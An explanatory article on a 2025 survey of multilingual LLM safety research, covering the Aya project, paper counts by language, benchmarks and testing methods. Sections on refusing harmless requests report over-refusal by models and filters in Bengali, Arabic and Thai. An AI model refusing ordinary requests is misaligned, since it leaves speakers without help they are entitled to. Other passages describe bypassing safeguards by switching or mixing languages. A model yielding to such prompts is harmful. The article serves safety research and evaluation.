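# The 2025 survey of multilingual LLM safety research by Brown University and Cohere Labs

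## What is the survey, and what criticism does it build on?

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) is a survey of academic work on the safety of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach of Brown University wrote it with Beyza Ermis, Marzieh Fadaee and Julia Kreutzer of Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. They released a first version in May 2025 and published the final one that November at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology. They reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, and their main claim is that LLM safety research overwhelmingly focuses on English and that the imbalance has grown. Even Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language, gets about a tenth as much work as English.

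Safety research here means work on preventing harmful output or misuse. It includes work on jailbreaking (using a specially worded prompt to get around a model's refusals), toxic and biased output, factual errors, privacy, policy, and the training methods known as alignment. Yong and colleagues use "language gap" to mean the difference in the amount of such research between English and other languages. A safety gap, by contrast, is a difference in how a model behaves from one language to another, and most criticism before the survey was about model behaviour.

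### Safety training and the limits of translation

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, a good deal of it abusive, false or dangerous. Developers then use safety alignment, a kind of training, to make the model avoid harmful output and, in particular, refuse harmful requests. In red-teaming, people test a model by trying to get harmful answers out of it before anyone else does.

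Both need examples in the language concerned, and most languages have few. Researchers call a language high-resource if it has plenty of digital text and labelled data, and low-resource if it has little. A language with more speakers does not always have more data. In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) sorted the 101 languages of a multilingual model from Cohere on a scale that earlier researchers had built from data catalogues and Wikipedia. Latin was in the middle group, while Gujarati, which tens of millions of people speak, was in the lower one with about half of the list.

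The easy remedy is to translate English safety data into other languages. One problem is that the same word can be harmless in one place and an insult in another. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which is used in South-East Asia to disparage a person of Asian descent who seems to have given up their own culture for Western ways (yellow on the outside, white on the inside). Annotators who compile a list of slurs for American users may well leave the word out, and it would then be missing from the translated list too.

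Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) warned in the policy paper *Translating Safety* that translating harmful test prompts from English can also remove their harmful intent or turn them into nonsense. A model that gives a harmless answer to a garbled prompt will look safe in the target language, even though the prompt did not test its safety.

### Safety work in the Aya project

In 2023, two of the survey's authors, Yong and Bach, found with Cristina Menghini that GPT-4's safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) lists newer multilingual safety benchmarks and training methods. It also criticises those benchmarks for checking only whether a model refuses, so that they miss a model that goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) still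 raises the older concern, saying that people in the Global South often use off-the-shelf models with safety filters that developers designed in English and validated on high-resource benchmarks.

The criticism that leads most directly to the survey came out of Aya, a multi-year project in which Cohere's lab, then called Cohere For AI, built and publicly released multilingual models and datasets. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Aya had 3,000 collaborators in 119 countries. It also describes what a shortage of resources looks like in practice. The Burmese group started with 35 motivated volunteers, but its contributions stopped suddenly when civil war broke out. Elsewhere, video calls ended early because the power went out.

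Yong, Fadaee and Kreutzer co-wrote the Aya model paper of February 2024 with Üstün and others. The team fine-tuned (further trained) mT5, an existing model with 13 billion parameters, to follow instructions in 101 languages. Before the model had any safety training, annotators proficient in English, Arabic and Hindi judged 89 to 90% of its answers to a set of harmful requests to be harmful, with almost no difference between the three languages.

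Other researchers had found models to be less safe outside English, but Aya's safety was similar across languages because nobody had made it safe in English first. This suggests that the safety gap comes more from lopsided safety training than from the languages themselves. GPT-4, the team's second judge, gave lower rates for Zulu (65%) and Scottish Gaelic (71%), but Üstün and colleagues attributed this to Aya's weaker command of those languages, which made it less able to write anything accurate enough to help an attacker.

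The remedy they tried is called safety context distillation. They first added a preamble before every request, instructing the model to check for harmful content or intent and to refuse if it found any. With the preamble, the model refused 88% of harmful requests on average. But preambles are known to make models refuse harmless requests too, and this one, which listed forbidden things, made toxic output about some racial and gender groups more likely in open-ended writing. So the team used the preamble only to produce training data. They had an early version of Aya answer harmful requests with the preamble, then paired its answers, most of them refusals, with the same requests without the preamble. They fine-tuned the model on those pairs so that it learned to refuse without the instruction.

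Harmful answers fell to between 4 and 11% in the three languages with human judges, with Hindi the worst. GPT-4 rated answers in eleven languages and judged about 5% harmful on average. The safety training also lowered scores on general benchmarks by 0.2 to 3.2 points. The team used machine translation to extend the training to Aya's other languages but did not trust those translations enough to test with them, so for about ninety languages the paper does not measure whether the refusals work.

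A separate check for toxicity and bias, in 18 languages, had a different problem. The automatic scorer, Perspective API, rated Aya's output as markedly more toxic in German and Portuguese than in other languages, but earlier work had found that it rates German text as more toxic than the equivalent English text.

### Global and local harms

Aya's safety training relied on existing harmful requests, mostly in translation. Translation works fairly well for a request for bomb-making instructions, which is dangerous in any language. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) calls such harms global and distinguishes them from local harms, which a reader can fully understand only with some knowledge of a culture or its history. One of its local examples is a prompt in Filipino that asks why the Badjao should not be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group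 whom the Philippine education system has left out, and a reader who does not know that may find the question merely odd.

The team, which included Ermis, Fadaee and Kreutzer, paid native speakers of eight languages (English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino) to write harmful prompts and label each as global or local. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local. The local share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, which may reflect differences between the annotators as much as between the languages.

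They then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 in six of the languages, leaving out Serbian and Filipino because the model did not cover them. Cohere's Command R+ model generated variants of 100 human-written prompts per language, two models answered each variant, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. These pairs made up about 15% of the training data, and the rest was general-purpose examples. They first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to where it started.

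Harmful answers fell by 54.7% across the six languages. The trained model's answers to ordinary questions beat the original model's 71% of the time, but the trained model was worse at translation. French improved least, and local harms in French increased, which Aakanksha and colleagues could not explain.

The team was surprised by how closely the two kinds of harm were related. Training with DPO on local harms alone cut global harms by 77.8%, whereas training on global harms alone cut them by 66.2%. If that holds for other models, developers who delay collecting culture-specific data also give up some protection against global harms.

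The size of these effects is less certain than the precise figures make it seem, because GPT-4 judged the answers. Native speakers who rated a sample found far more harm. They rated 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4. After training, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. By the human ratings, training reduced harmful answers by about 46%. Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement between GPT-4 and the annotators as high, but it was only 67% for the original model. They also concede that such a judge may be poorly calibrated for local harms, which the dataset was meant to include.

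### From testing models to counting papers

*Translating Safety*, which Fadaee, Ermis and Kreutzer also co-wrote, presented these results to policymakers in December 2024. Peppin and colleagues pointed to that year's international efforts, such as the safety commitments that 16 companies signed in Seoul and the first meeting of a network of AI safety institutes, and argued that such efforts often overlook language. Safety work that fits English and North American norms leaves speakers of other languages less protected and lets people get around the safeguards by switching languages. Their five recommendations include hiring annotators who know the relevant languages and cultures, and reporting which languages a model covers.

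*The Multilingual Divide*, which Peppin and colleagues released on 28 May 2025, also explains why the problem may reinforce itself. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and they use models to grade the results. Both practices work best in languages that models already handle well, so the difference between those languages and the rest is likely to grow. This is a prediction based on reasoning, as the paper does not track the difference over time. The paper also uses "language gap" more broadly than the survey does, to mean the difference in how well models serve different languages.

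Peppin and colleagues accept translated training data for rare languages because, in their experience, its volume makes up for its awkwardness. They are stricter about tests, and want people to correct the translations in any that researchers rely on heavily.

One of their recommendations comes close to describing the survey: it calls for analyses of language coverage across safety research, for example by checking published reports for safety measures in different languages. The published survey cites neither policy paper, and Yong and colleagues do not present it as part of Aya. It is connected to that work through Ermis, Fadaee and Kreutzer, who co-authored both policy papers, and through its citations of the Aya model paper and *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*.

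The Aya researchers had examined models and the data that goes into them. They wrote prompts, ran a model and counted harmful answers. Yong and colleagues instead examined the research itself, recording the languages and the safety topic of each paper. If one model gives a harmful answer in Hindi, its developer can fix it, but a shortage of papers on Hindi suggests that the next developer will also be short of tests and methods.

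Counting papers cannot show that any particular model is unsafe, so the survey relies on earlier experiments for that evidence. Later writers sometimes conflate the two. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the survey for the claim that neglect in research leads to English safety standards that do not carry over to other languages. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026) cites it, together with *The Multilingual Divide*, for the claim that languages with little data tend to have weaker protection. Yong and colleagues measured the neglect, but the claim that it causes weaker protection is a plausible inference rather than a result of their count.

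The survey also looks briefly at developers. Among the top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, 24 came with a technical report. Twenty of these models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety alignment and red-teaming. Companies may have done more of this work than they reported.

Yong and colleagues cite the Aya model paper, which three of them co-wrote, and Meta's report on its Llama 3 models as evidence that red-teaming is mostly limited to the languages developers used in fine-tuning.

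## How were the papers counted, and is the language gap growing?

### Choosing and labelling the papers

Yong and colleagues took papers from the *ACL venues, the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They believe researchers there work on a wider range of languages than those at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. They selected papers published from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", then labelled them by hand.

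The annotators gave each paper one of seven topic labels. Six are the safety topics already listed, from jailbreaking to alignment, and the alignment label also covers papers that span several of the other topics. The seventh is for papers unrelated to LLM safety, and the team discarded the 28% of papers that received it. The annotators also recorded which languages each paper studies and whether it names them. If a paper didn't name its languages, they looked up the datasets it used.

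Yong and colleagues released a data file with 310 rows, each containing a paper's title, abstract, year and labels. The file presumably includes the discarded papers, since one of its topic labels is "others". The "nearly 300" publications mentioned in the survey's abstract also include them. The yearly counts add up to 218 papers, and the findings about languages are based on those.

To check the labels, the team ran four rounds in which two annotators independently labelled the same 20 papers, with different papers each round. The team measured agreement on three of the labels with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.83 for the topic, 0.81 for whether a paper includes any language other than English, and 0.80 for whether it names its languages. For the lists of languages, the team used Jaccard similarity, the number of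 languages both annotators listed divided by the number at least one of them listed, which averaged 0.96.

These are good scores, although the highest is less impressive than it looks, because most of the papers study only English and the Jaccard similarity is 1 whenever both annotators write just "English". Agreement on topics varied considerably between pairs of annotators, and Yong and colleagues expect most of their errors to be in the topic labels.

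The most important label for measuring the language gap is whether a paper covers languages other than English. If about three-quarters of the papers are English-only, a kappa of 0.81 means that two annotators agree on this label for roughly 93% of papers. The remaining disagreements are far too few to overturn the finding that English dominates, but they could change the results for a year with only a dozen papers.

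### Numbers and shares

The survey's chart shows the number of English-only papers for each year and groups all other papers together, whether they cover one other language or several. The shares in the last column were calculated from these counts, since the survey does not give them.

| Year | English-only papers | All other papers | Difference | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 86% |
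| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 77% |
| Total | 169 | 49 | 120 | 78% |

Yong and colleagues cite the rise in the difference from 5 papers to 83 as evidence that the gap is growing. The difference would have risen even if both groups had grown at the same rate, and the English-only share was lower in 2024 than in 2020.

The fall in the English-only share doesn't mean much either. There were only seven papers in 2020, and if one of the six English-only papers had included a second language, that year's share would have been 71%. The last two years are a firmer basis for comparison. From 2023 to 2024, the number of English-only papers grew 4.5 times and the number of others grew 4.4 times. So the share has probably stayed at a little over three-quarters while the amount of research grew sharply. Because 70% of all the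 papers are from 2024, the survey tells us more about that year than about a five-year trend.

The counts don't support Yong and colleagues' statement that the increase in papers is disproportionately concentrated in English-only research. There were 146 more papers in 2024 than in 2020, and English-only papers made up 112 of that increase. That is 77%, which is lower than the English-only share of papers in 2020.

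The difference in the number of papers matters because a hundred extra English papers a year may produce tests and methods that nobody tries in Hindi, which would put Hindi speakers at a disadvantage. The share of papers is a better measure of whether researchers are turning away from other languages, and it shows no sign that they are.

It is also unclear whether safety research is more centred on English than the rest of the field. Yong and colleagues suggest that the inequalities known across language technology may be even more pronounced in safety research. A study of peer review, *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* by Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), sorted 7,906 papers by the languages they study. The papers were on natural language processing (NLP), the field to which most *ACL work belongs, and 6,152 of them (78%) studied only English, the same share as in the survey.

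The comparison is rough. The papers Barkhordar and colleagues studied date from 2023 to 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, sorted them, mostly from titles and abstracts. If an abstract named no language but mentioned a well-known English benchmark, the model was to label the paper English. On 100 papers the team labelled by hand, it got 93% exactly right. Even so, the match suggests that safety researchers neglect other languages about as much as their colleagues in NLP do.

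### Languages studied in groups

Chinese ranks second, with roughly twenty papers in five years, about a tenth as many as English. Yong and colleagues found lower-ranked languages, such as Arabic and Spanish, mainly in papers that cover many languages at once. Afrikaans appears in a single paper, alongside about thirty other languages.

Yong and colleagues object to what they call studying languages "in herds", because a paper on thirty languages cannot cover the particular harms or taboos of any one of them in much depth. They would like to see more focused work, such as a paper on offensive language in Nepali social media and another on disinformation in Bulgarian.

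The survey does not include a count of papers that study a single language other than English, but its chart of venues allows an estimate. Workshops account for 25.0% of these papers and 19.2% of multilingual papers. The two groups total about 49 papers, so the percentages are consistent with 6 of 24 single-language papers and 5 of 26 multilingual ones. About half of the papers that go beyond English therefore probably concentrate on a single language.

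This is consistent with the finding about herds, because Yong and colleagues counted by language. A paper that covers thirty languages adds to the count for each one, while a paper on Nepali alone adds only to the count for Nepali. Most languages in the survey therefore appear mainly in large comparisons, even though these may be only about half of the papers.

English-only papers outnumber multilingual ones in all six safety topics, even toxicity and bias, where what counts as an insult or a stereotype depends heavily on language and culture. The gaps are widest in alignment and jailbreaking, and there is almost no multilingual work on privacy and policy. The survey again compares numbers of papers, so a popular topic can have a wide gap even if its English-only share is typical.

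### Papers that never name English

The word "English" never appears in 50.6% of the English-only papers, while every paper on another language, or on several, names its languages. The linguist Emily Bender has long urged NLP researchers to name the language they study, even when it is English, a practice known as Bender's rule.

Yong and colleagues give two reasons to follow the rule in safety research. Safety alignment does not always carry over from one language to another, so readers need to know in which languages a result has held up. And if papers do not name the languages they cover, nobody can track whether coverage is improving.

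The contrast between 50.6% and zero is a little unfair to English-only papers, since it is hard to write about a language such as Nepali without naming it. The survey's introduction also overstates the finding by saying that only half of English papers document the limitations of their language coverage. The annotators recorded whether a paper names its language, and a paper can mention English without treating it as a limitation.

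The omission also affects the survey's own count. For about 85 papers, roughly half of the English-only group, the annotators had to work out the language from the datasets. Yong and colleagues admit they may have overlooked languages that a paper does not state prominently, which would make the English-only count too high. However, they are confident that they did not miss papers whose main subject is multilingual safety.

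Yong and colleagues want the organisers of *ACL conferences to publish which languages each paper studies. This would take little work, because researchers can already enter the languages when they submit a paper through OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, though that information is private. Publishing it would mean that counts like the survey's need far less labelling by hand. If it had been public, Barkhordar and colleagues would not have needed a language model to guess the languages of nearly 8,000 papers.

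### Workshops and reviewers

Yong and colleagues also report that safety papers on a single non-English language are 46% more likely than English-only papers to appear in workshops (25.0% versus 17.0%). Workshops are smaller meetings, usually held alongside a conference, and are generally easier to get a paper into. If there are only about 24 papers on a single non-English language, six of them appeared in workshops, compared with the four expected at the English-only rate. A difference of two papers could easily be due to chance.

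Yong and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the pattern, if it is real. Non-English safety research may face a higher barrier at prestigious conferences, or workshops may be better at fostering new areas of research.

The reviews themselves provide better evidence of a barrier. Barkhordar and colleagues looked for comments that judge a paper by its choice of language instead of its scientific merit. They hand-labelled 529 review excerpts, used them to test six language models, and ran the best one on 15,645 reviews from *ACL venues. It flagged such comments in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, 4.2% of reviews of papers that named several languages, and 0.4% of reviews of English-only papers.

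Some of these comments were favourable, such as praise for a paper merely because it dealt with a low-resource language. Unfavourable ones were more than twice as common for papers on a single non-English language. The usual complaint was that the authors had not shown that their method worked in other languages, though they had never claimed it did. One reviewer of a study on Korean, for example, wanted to see results for Japanese.

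This supports a suspicion that Yong and colleagues raise in a footnote. They counted only published papers, and they suggest that reviewers may prefer multilingual papers to those on one non-English language. If so, some of the missing research may have been written and then rejected. Barkhordar and colleagues cannot confirm that biased reviews lead to rejections, because most of the papers in their data were accepted. If biased reviews do have that effect, the true rate of bias is higher than the measured rate.

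To encourage more work beyond English, Yong and colleagues suggest that organisers set up special theme tracks, which invite submissions on a chosen subject, for multilingual safety. They also suggest shared tasks, in which many teams work on the same problem and data, based on multilingual safety benchmarks. The findings on reviewers are another reason for both. Unfavourable comments about language appeared in 2.2% of reviews of dataset and benchmark papers, against 0.7% for papers on new models, and a dataset usually has to be in a particular language. Reviewers for a multilingual safety track would presumably be less inclined to ask why a paper had not used English.

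### What the keywords miss

The count depends on whether a paper's abstract contains "safe" or "safety". Yong and colleagues consider these words a good proxy for the range of LLM safety research, but people who study hate speech or social bias often use neither. For example, in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (EMNLP 2022), Röttger, Nozza and colleagues trained models to detect hate speech in five languages other than English and found that a small amount of data in the target language was enough for strong performance. The paper's venue and year fit the survey, but the filter would have missed it because its abstract contains neither keyword.

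Yong and colleagues are inconsistent about whether detecting hate speech counts as LLM safety. They list it among the further directions that their three proposals leave out, but the papers on Nepali and Bulgarian that they praise are about detecting harmful posts on social media, and both languages appear in their chart. By that standard, the 2022 paper belongs in the count.

Adding it would noticeably change the result for 2022, when there were few papers. The survey has only two papers beyond English for that year, and a third would lower the English-only share from 85% to 79%. It is hard to say which way a broader search would move the result for the whole period, because it would also bring in English papers on hate speech and bias. Röttger and colleagues note that most hate speech datasets are in English. Repeating the search with words such as "toxic", "hate speech" and "bias" would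 answer the question.

The keywords may also exaggerate growth. "Safety" became a much more common label as chatbots spread, so some of the jump from 34 papers in 2023 to 153 in 2024 could come from researchers relabeling work they were already doing. That would affect English and other languages alike, unless researchers working on English adopted the word sooner.

Yong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed multilingual safety work that had not been peer reviewed or that appeared at machine-learning conferences. They call the survey a snapshot of a fast-moving field and warn that some labels may be wrong. They describe the two keywords as a good proxy but do not discuss what the keywords might leave out.

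### Later reviews

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (2026), a review by Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues in Warsaw, shows how much the choice of venues matters. It appeared at EACL, the European *ACL conference. The researchers searched Google Scholar in May 2025 for combinations of terms such as "toxicity detection", "bias mitigation" and "multilingual". The search returned about 2,500 results, and they checked titles and abstracts until two pages in a row contained nothing new, which happened at page ten. They added papers from an earlier review of safety datasets and from an AI search tool, read 68 papers in full and kept 43, dating from June 2021 to June 2025.

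Of those 43 papers, 24 appeared outside the *ACL venues, 13 of them as preprints, so the survey may have missed much multilingual safety research. But English-only papers appear outside *ACL venues too, and Yong and colleagues expected the machine-learning conferences to be less linguistically diverse, so the missed papers don't show that the survey's English-only share is too high.

The datasets in the 43 papers cover 111 languages, led by Chinese (in 22 datasets), French (19) and Italian (18). Many others, including Burmese and Tagalog, appear in only one. Krasnodębska and colleagues sorted the languages into six classes by how much digital text and labelled data they have. Nearly 90% of the datasets include a language from the top class, while 7.7% (apparently three out of 39) include one from the bottom class. The top class contains English, so any dataset that pairs English with other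 languages counts towards the first figure, which makes it less informative than the second.

As Krasnodębska and colleagues remark, the survey "extracted only basic information", such as languages and topics. Their own review has much more detail on each paper. They found, for instance, that 86% of the studies only tested models and did not train them to be safer, and that only 11 of the 43 proposed any way to reduce harm. But basic information is enough to work out how much research goes to each language, and the survey gathered it from five times as many papers. Its labels were also checked more thoroughly than those of Krasnodębska and colleagues, who had a second person extract the data for only two papers.

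They cannot tell from their review whether the language gap is growing, because they left out studies that deal only with English. They see a noticeable rise in multilingual safety papers from late 2023, which fits the survey's counts. They also cite the earlier dataset review, in which 78.5% of the listed safety datasets are exclusively in English, close to the survey's English-only share.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues also excluded purely English work from their more recent review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), so their numbers cannot update the share. They used filters and a language model to narrow about 1,500 search results to 50 papers, some of them from 2025 and 2026. They criticise earlier reviews, including the survey, for not following a formal method with explicit research questions, criteria for including papers and a record of how many dropped out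 at each stage. Yong and colleagues did state their venues, keywords and discard rate, but the criticism about research questions is fair.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full count with papers from 2025 or 2026. In October 2026, Azime, Alabi and colleagues at Masakhane, an organisation for NLP in African languages, still cited the survey for the claim that most AI safety research has focused on English. Their *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) assesses which African languages have enough data and support to be included in safety benchmarks, and does not count safety papers. Yong and colleagues had hoped that the same analysis a year later would give a more optimistic picture. The proceedings are public, as are the labels for the first five years, so another team could extend the count.

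## How should safety be tested across languages?

Yong and colleagues ask researchers to report a model's worst safety result as well as its average. They also recommend testing more languages, warning users about the ones left out, and writing test prompts the way multilingual people write.

### Average and worst-case scores

A multilingual safety test usually gives a model the same harmful prompts in several languages. The model's harmlessness score in a language is the percentage of its answers that a grader judges safe. Researchers often average these scores, but a model can have a good average and still be dangerous in one of the languages. Yong and colleagues therefore want papers to also include the worst-case score, which is the model's lowest harmlessness score in any language tested.

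Yong and colleagues take their example from *All Languages Matter*, in which Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) tested four chatbots of the time in ten languages. Yong and colleagues added a worst-case column to the results. In the table below, the two columns for all languages come from the survey. The two for eight languages are extra calculations from the same scores, leaving out Arabic and Bengali because Llama-2 has no scores for them.

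| Model | Average, all languages | Worst case, all languages | Average, eight languages | Worst case, eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.56 | 62.6 (Bengali) | 87.8 | 79.0 (Japanese) |
| PaLM-2 | 82.17 | 70.1 (Japanese) | 82.6 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama-2 | 77.53 | 63.5 (Hindi) | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 69.32 | 18.4 (Bengali) | 78.9 | 36.8 (Hindi) |

ChatGPT has a better average than Google's PaLM-2, but its lowest score, in Bengali, is below PaLM-2's lowest. Vicuna, an open-source chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA, scores above 83 in six languages but 18.4 in Bengali. Yong and colleagues warn that Vicuna's high average could lead someone to release it to Bengali speakers.

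But Vicuna has the lowest average of the four models, so anyone choosing by average would already have avoided it. The results for the eight shared languages illustrate the survey's point better. Across those languages, Vicuna's average is higher than that of Meta's Llama-2 (78.9 to 77.5), even though barely a third of Vicuna's answers in Hindi were safe.

The worst-case score can also mislead, because adding a language can lower it but never raise it. In the survey's worst-case column, Llama-2 (63.5) looks slightly safer than ChatGPT (62.6), but ChatGPT did better in all eight languages in which both have scores. Llama-2's worst-case score is higher only because it has no score in Bengali, which Wang and colleagues treated as a language it did not support. A developer could likewise raise a model's worst-case score by testing it in fewer languages. Worst-case scores are comparable only between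 models tested in the same languages.

A worst-case score also depends on the translations and grading in a single language. Without Bengali, ChatGPT would beat PaLM-2 on both measures. Wang and colleagues took most of their 2,800 prompts from a Chinese dataset, translated them with Google Translate and paid professionals to correct the results. They then translated the chatbots' answers into English and had ChatGPT grade them. Human annotators checked 1,400 of the grades and found 88.5% correct. If all the mistakes went in one direction, they would shift a score by 11.5 points, more than the 7.5 points separating the worst cases of ChatGPT and PaLM-2. A larger human check, of 4,000 answers, left out Bengali, Arabic and Vicuna. Vicuna's 18.4 is probably too low for grading errors to explain, but the order of the other three is less certain.

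Other AI graders of the time were no better. Claude 3 called 85.1% of ChatGPT's answers unsafe, while human annotators called 7.7% unsafe. The quality of AI grading still varies by language. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, describes a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute that used more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. AI graders and human experts disagreed markedly in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The Forum advises developers to check an AI grader separately in each language before relying on it.

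Most of these problems become visible if researchers publish a score for every language, as Wang and colleagues did. Readers can then calculate the average, find the worst case or compare results on shared languages.

Many benchmarks already allow this. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 for safety and 10 for general abilities. They scored each from 0 to 2 on up to nine criteria, which cover how authentic the language is, how well the test fits the local culture, and how openly it reports results. The safety benchmarks did best on per-language reporting, averaging 1.44.

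Mustafa and Wu list scores combined across languages as a recurring fault of these benchmarks, but their table suggests a smaller problem. All seven safety benchmarks that scored zero for per-language reporting cover only one language, so they had nothing to break down. Only one of the benchmarks covering several languages scored below full marks on this measure. Per-language figures usually exist, but people may quote only the average.

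Yong and colleagues also suggest setting a separate safety threshold for each language, to suit its culture and users. They do not say who would set the thresholds or how.

### Untested languages

A model can be useful in a language that its developers never tested. It can learn from text in that language accidentally included in English training data, or outside developers can adapt it. Meta reported red-teaming results for Llama 3 in eight languages, six of them high-resource, and other developers have since adapted the model for Indonesian, which is not one of the eight.

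Yong and colleagues therefore ask for better ways to detect such accidental learning, and for disclaimers that name the languages without safety alignment. Speakers could then decide whether to use the model, but only if the warning reaches them. A line in an English technical report will not help someone in Jakarta who uses an adapted model inside another company's app. Whoever adapts a model would therefore need to test it again and pass the warning on.

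Developers also have to decide which of the world's more than 7,000 languages to test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers: full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum standard of safety for low-resource ones. Developers would choose the high-priority languages partly by number of speakers and partly by where attackers are likely to be. Jailbreaking tests should cover more languages, because an attacker can use a language that has few ordinary users.

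The brief is mainly about preventing attacks, while the survey is also about the people who speak these languages. Under the tiers, low-resource languages would get the least testing, and disclaimers would matter most for their speakers.

Low-resource languages have few safety tests of their own. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review focus on these languages, compared with 9 of the 10 benchmarks for general abilities. Researchers can build tests in these languages, but they have seldom done so for safety.

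### Mixed and informal language

Adding languages to a benchmark one at a time still leaves out much of how people write. Many multilingual speakers code-switch, or mix languages within one utterance, and many Arabic speakers type Arabic in Latin letters in online chats. Yong and colleagues cite several studies in which models that refused harmful requests in standard language refused them less reliably when the language was mixed or informal. Researchers in Indonesia also found that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave substantially more unsafe answers in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese.

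People who depart from textbook language are mostly just chatting, so this isn't purely a security problem. If safeguards work best in textbook language, they protect these users less in their everyday conversations.

Mustafa and Wu scored 27 safety benchmarks on nine criteria, and dialect and code-switching had the lowest average, 0.44 out of 2. Eighteen benchmarks scored zero on this criterion and only three got full marks. Two of the three come from Singapore, where many people speak Singlish, a creole that draws on English, Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Mustafa and Wu found no comparable safety benchmark for South Asia or West Africa, where code-switching is just as common.

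The 0.44 average is approximate. Mustafa scored all the benchmarks, and Wu independently re-scored only 12 of them. Their agreement was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.43 overall and 0.21 on dialect and code-switching. They then resolved their disagreements, clarified the definitions and updated the scores. A stricter or more generous scorer might get a different average, though probably not one that makes these benchmarks look strong on everyday language.

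### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused every request in Bengali would get a perfect harmlessness score in that language but be useless to Bengali speakers. Neither an average nor a worst-case harmlessness score reveals this over-refusal. Developers trying to improve the worst-case score may even cause it, since the quickest way to raise a language's low score is to make the model refuse more often in that language.

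Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measure over-refusal. One of them, LinguaSafe, found that Claude was less likely to give harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more likely to treat harmless requests in those languages as dangerous. Testing only for harmful answers would therefore make Claude seem to serve Arabic and Thai speakers better than English speakers.

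Filters outside the model can be much worse. Some block any text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the theory that attacks look unusual. But ordinary Bengali also scores as unusual when a filter is built around English. In a study that Mustafa and Wu cite, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless questions that mixed languages.

Developers measure both harmful responses and unnecessary refusals. Anthropic, for example, reports rates of harmless responses and over-refusal for Claude Opus 5. Reporting both rates together for each language would show whether a model handles requests in that language well or just refuses more of them.

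### Is English always the safest language?

Much of the argument for multilingual testing depends on the assumption that models are safest in English and become less safe the fewer resources a language has. Early results supported this. All four chatbots that Wang and colleagues tested gave the fewest unsafe answers in English. In tests with MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, models gave about three times as many harmful answers in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

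*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from five developers on the MultiJail prompts. It covered 61 configurations, each a model with particular settings for output randomness. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million answers. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the grades. One agreed with 93% of them on whether the answer was safe, and the other agreed with 97%.

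A model may fail a safety test because it is weak in general, because it is weak in that language, or because the prompt is unusually difficult or badly translated. A raw failure rate does not separate these causes, so Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. They treated the configurations as pupils and safe answers as correct answers.

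In their equation, the probability of a safe answer is σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]). Here θ is the configuration's general safety, and δ adjusts it for how the configuration does in the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the general difficulty of the language is γ, and any extra difficulty that this prompt has in this language is τ. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α is larger for prompts that distinguish sharply between safer and less safe configurations.

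For 22 of the 61 configurations, English was the least safe of the ten languages, less safe than even Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English answers and 12.3% of Bengali answers were unsafe. GPT models often followed the older pattern and were least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

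The number 22 overstates how broad the finding is, because the 61 configurations come from only 16 models. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16. The size of the difference also varies. DeepSeek's configurations gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, so being least safe in English matters much less for them than for Grok.

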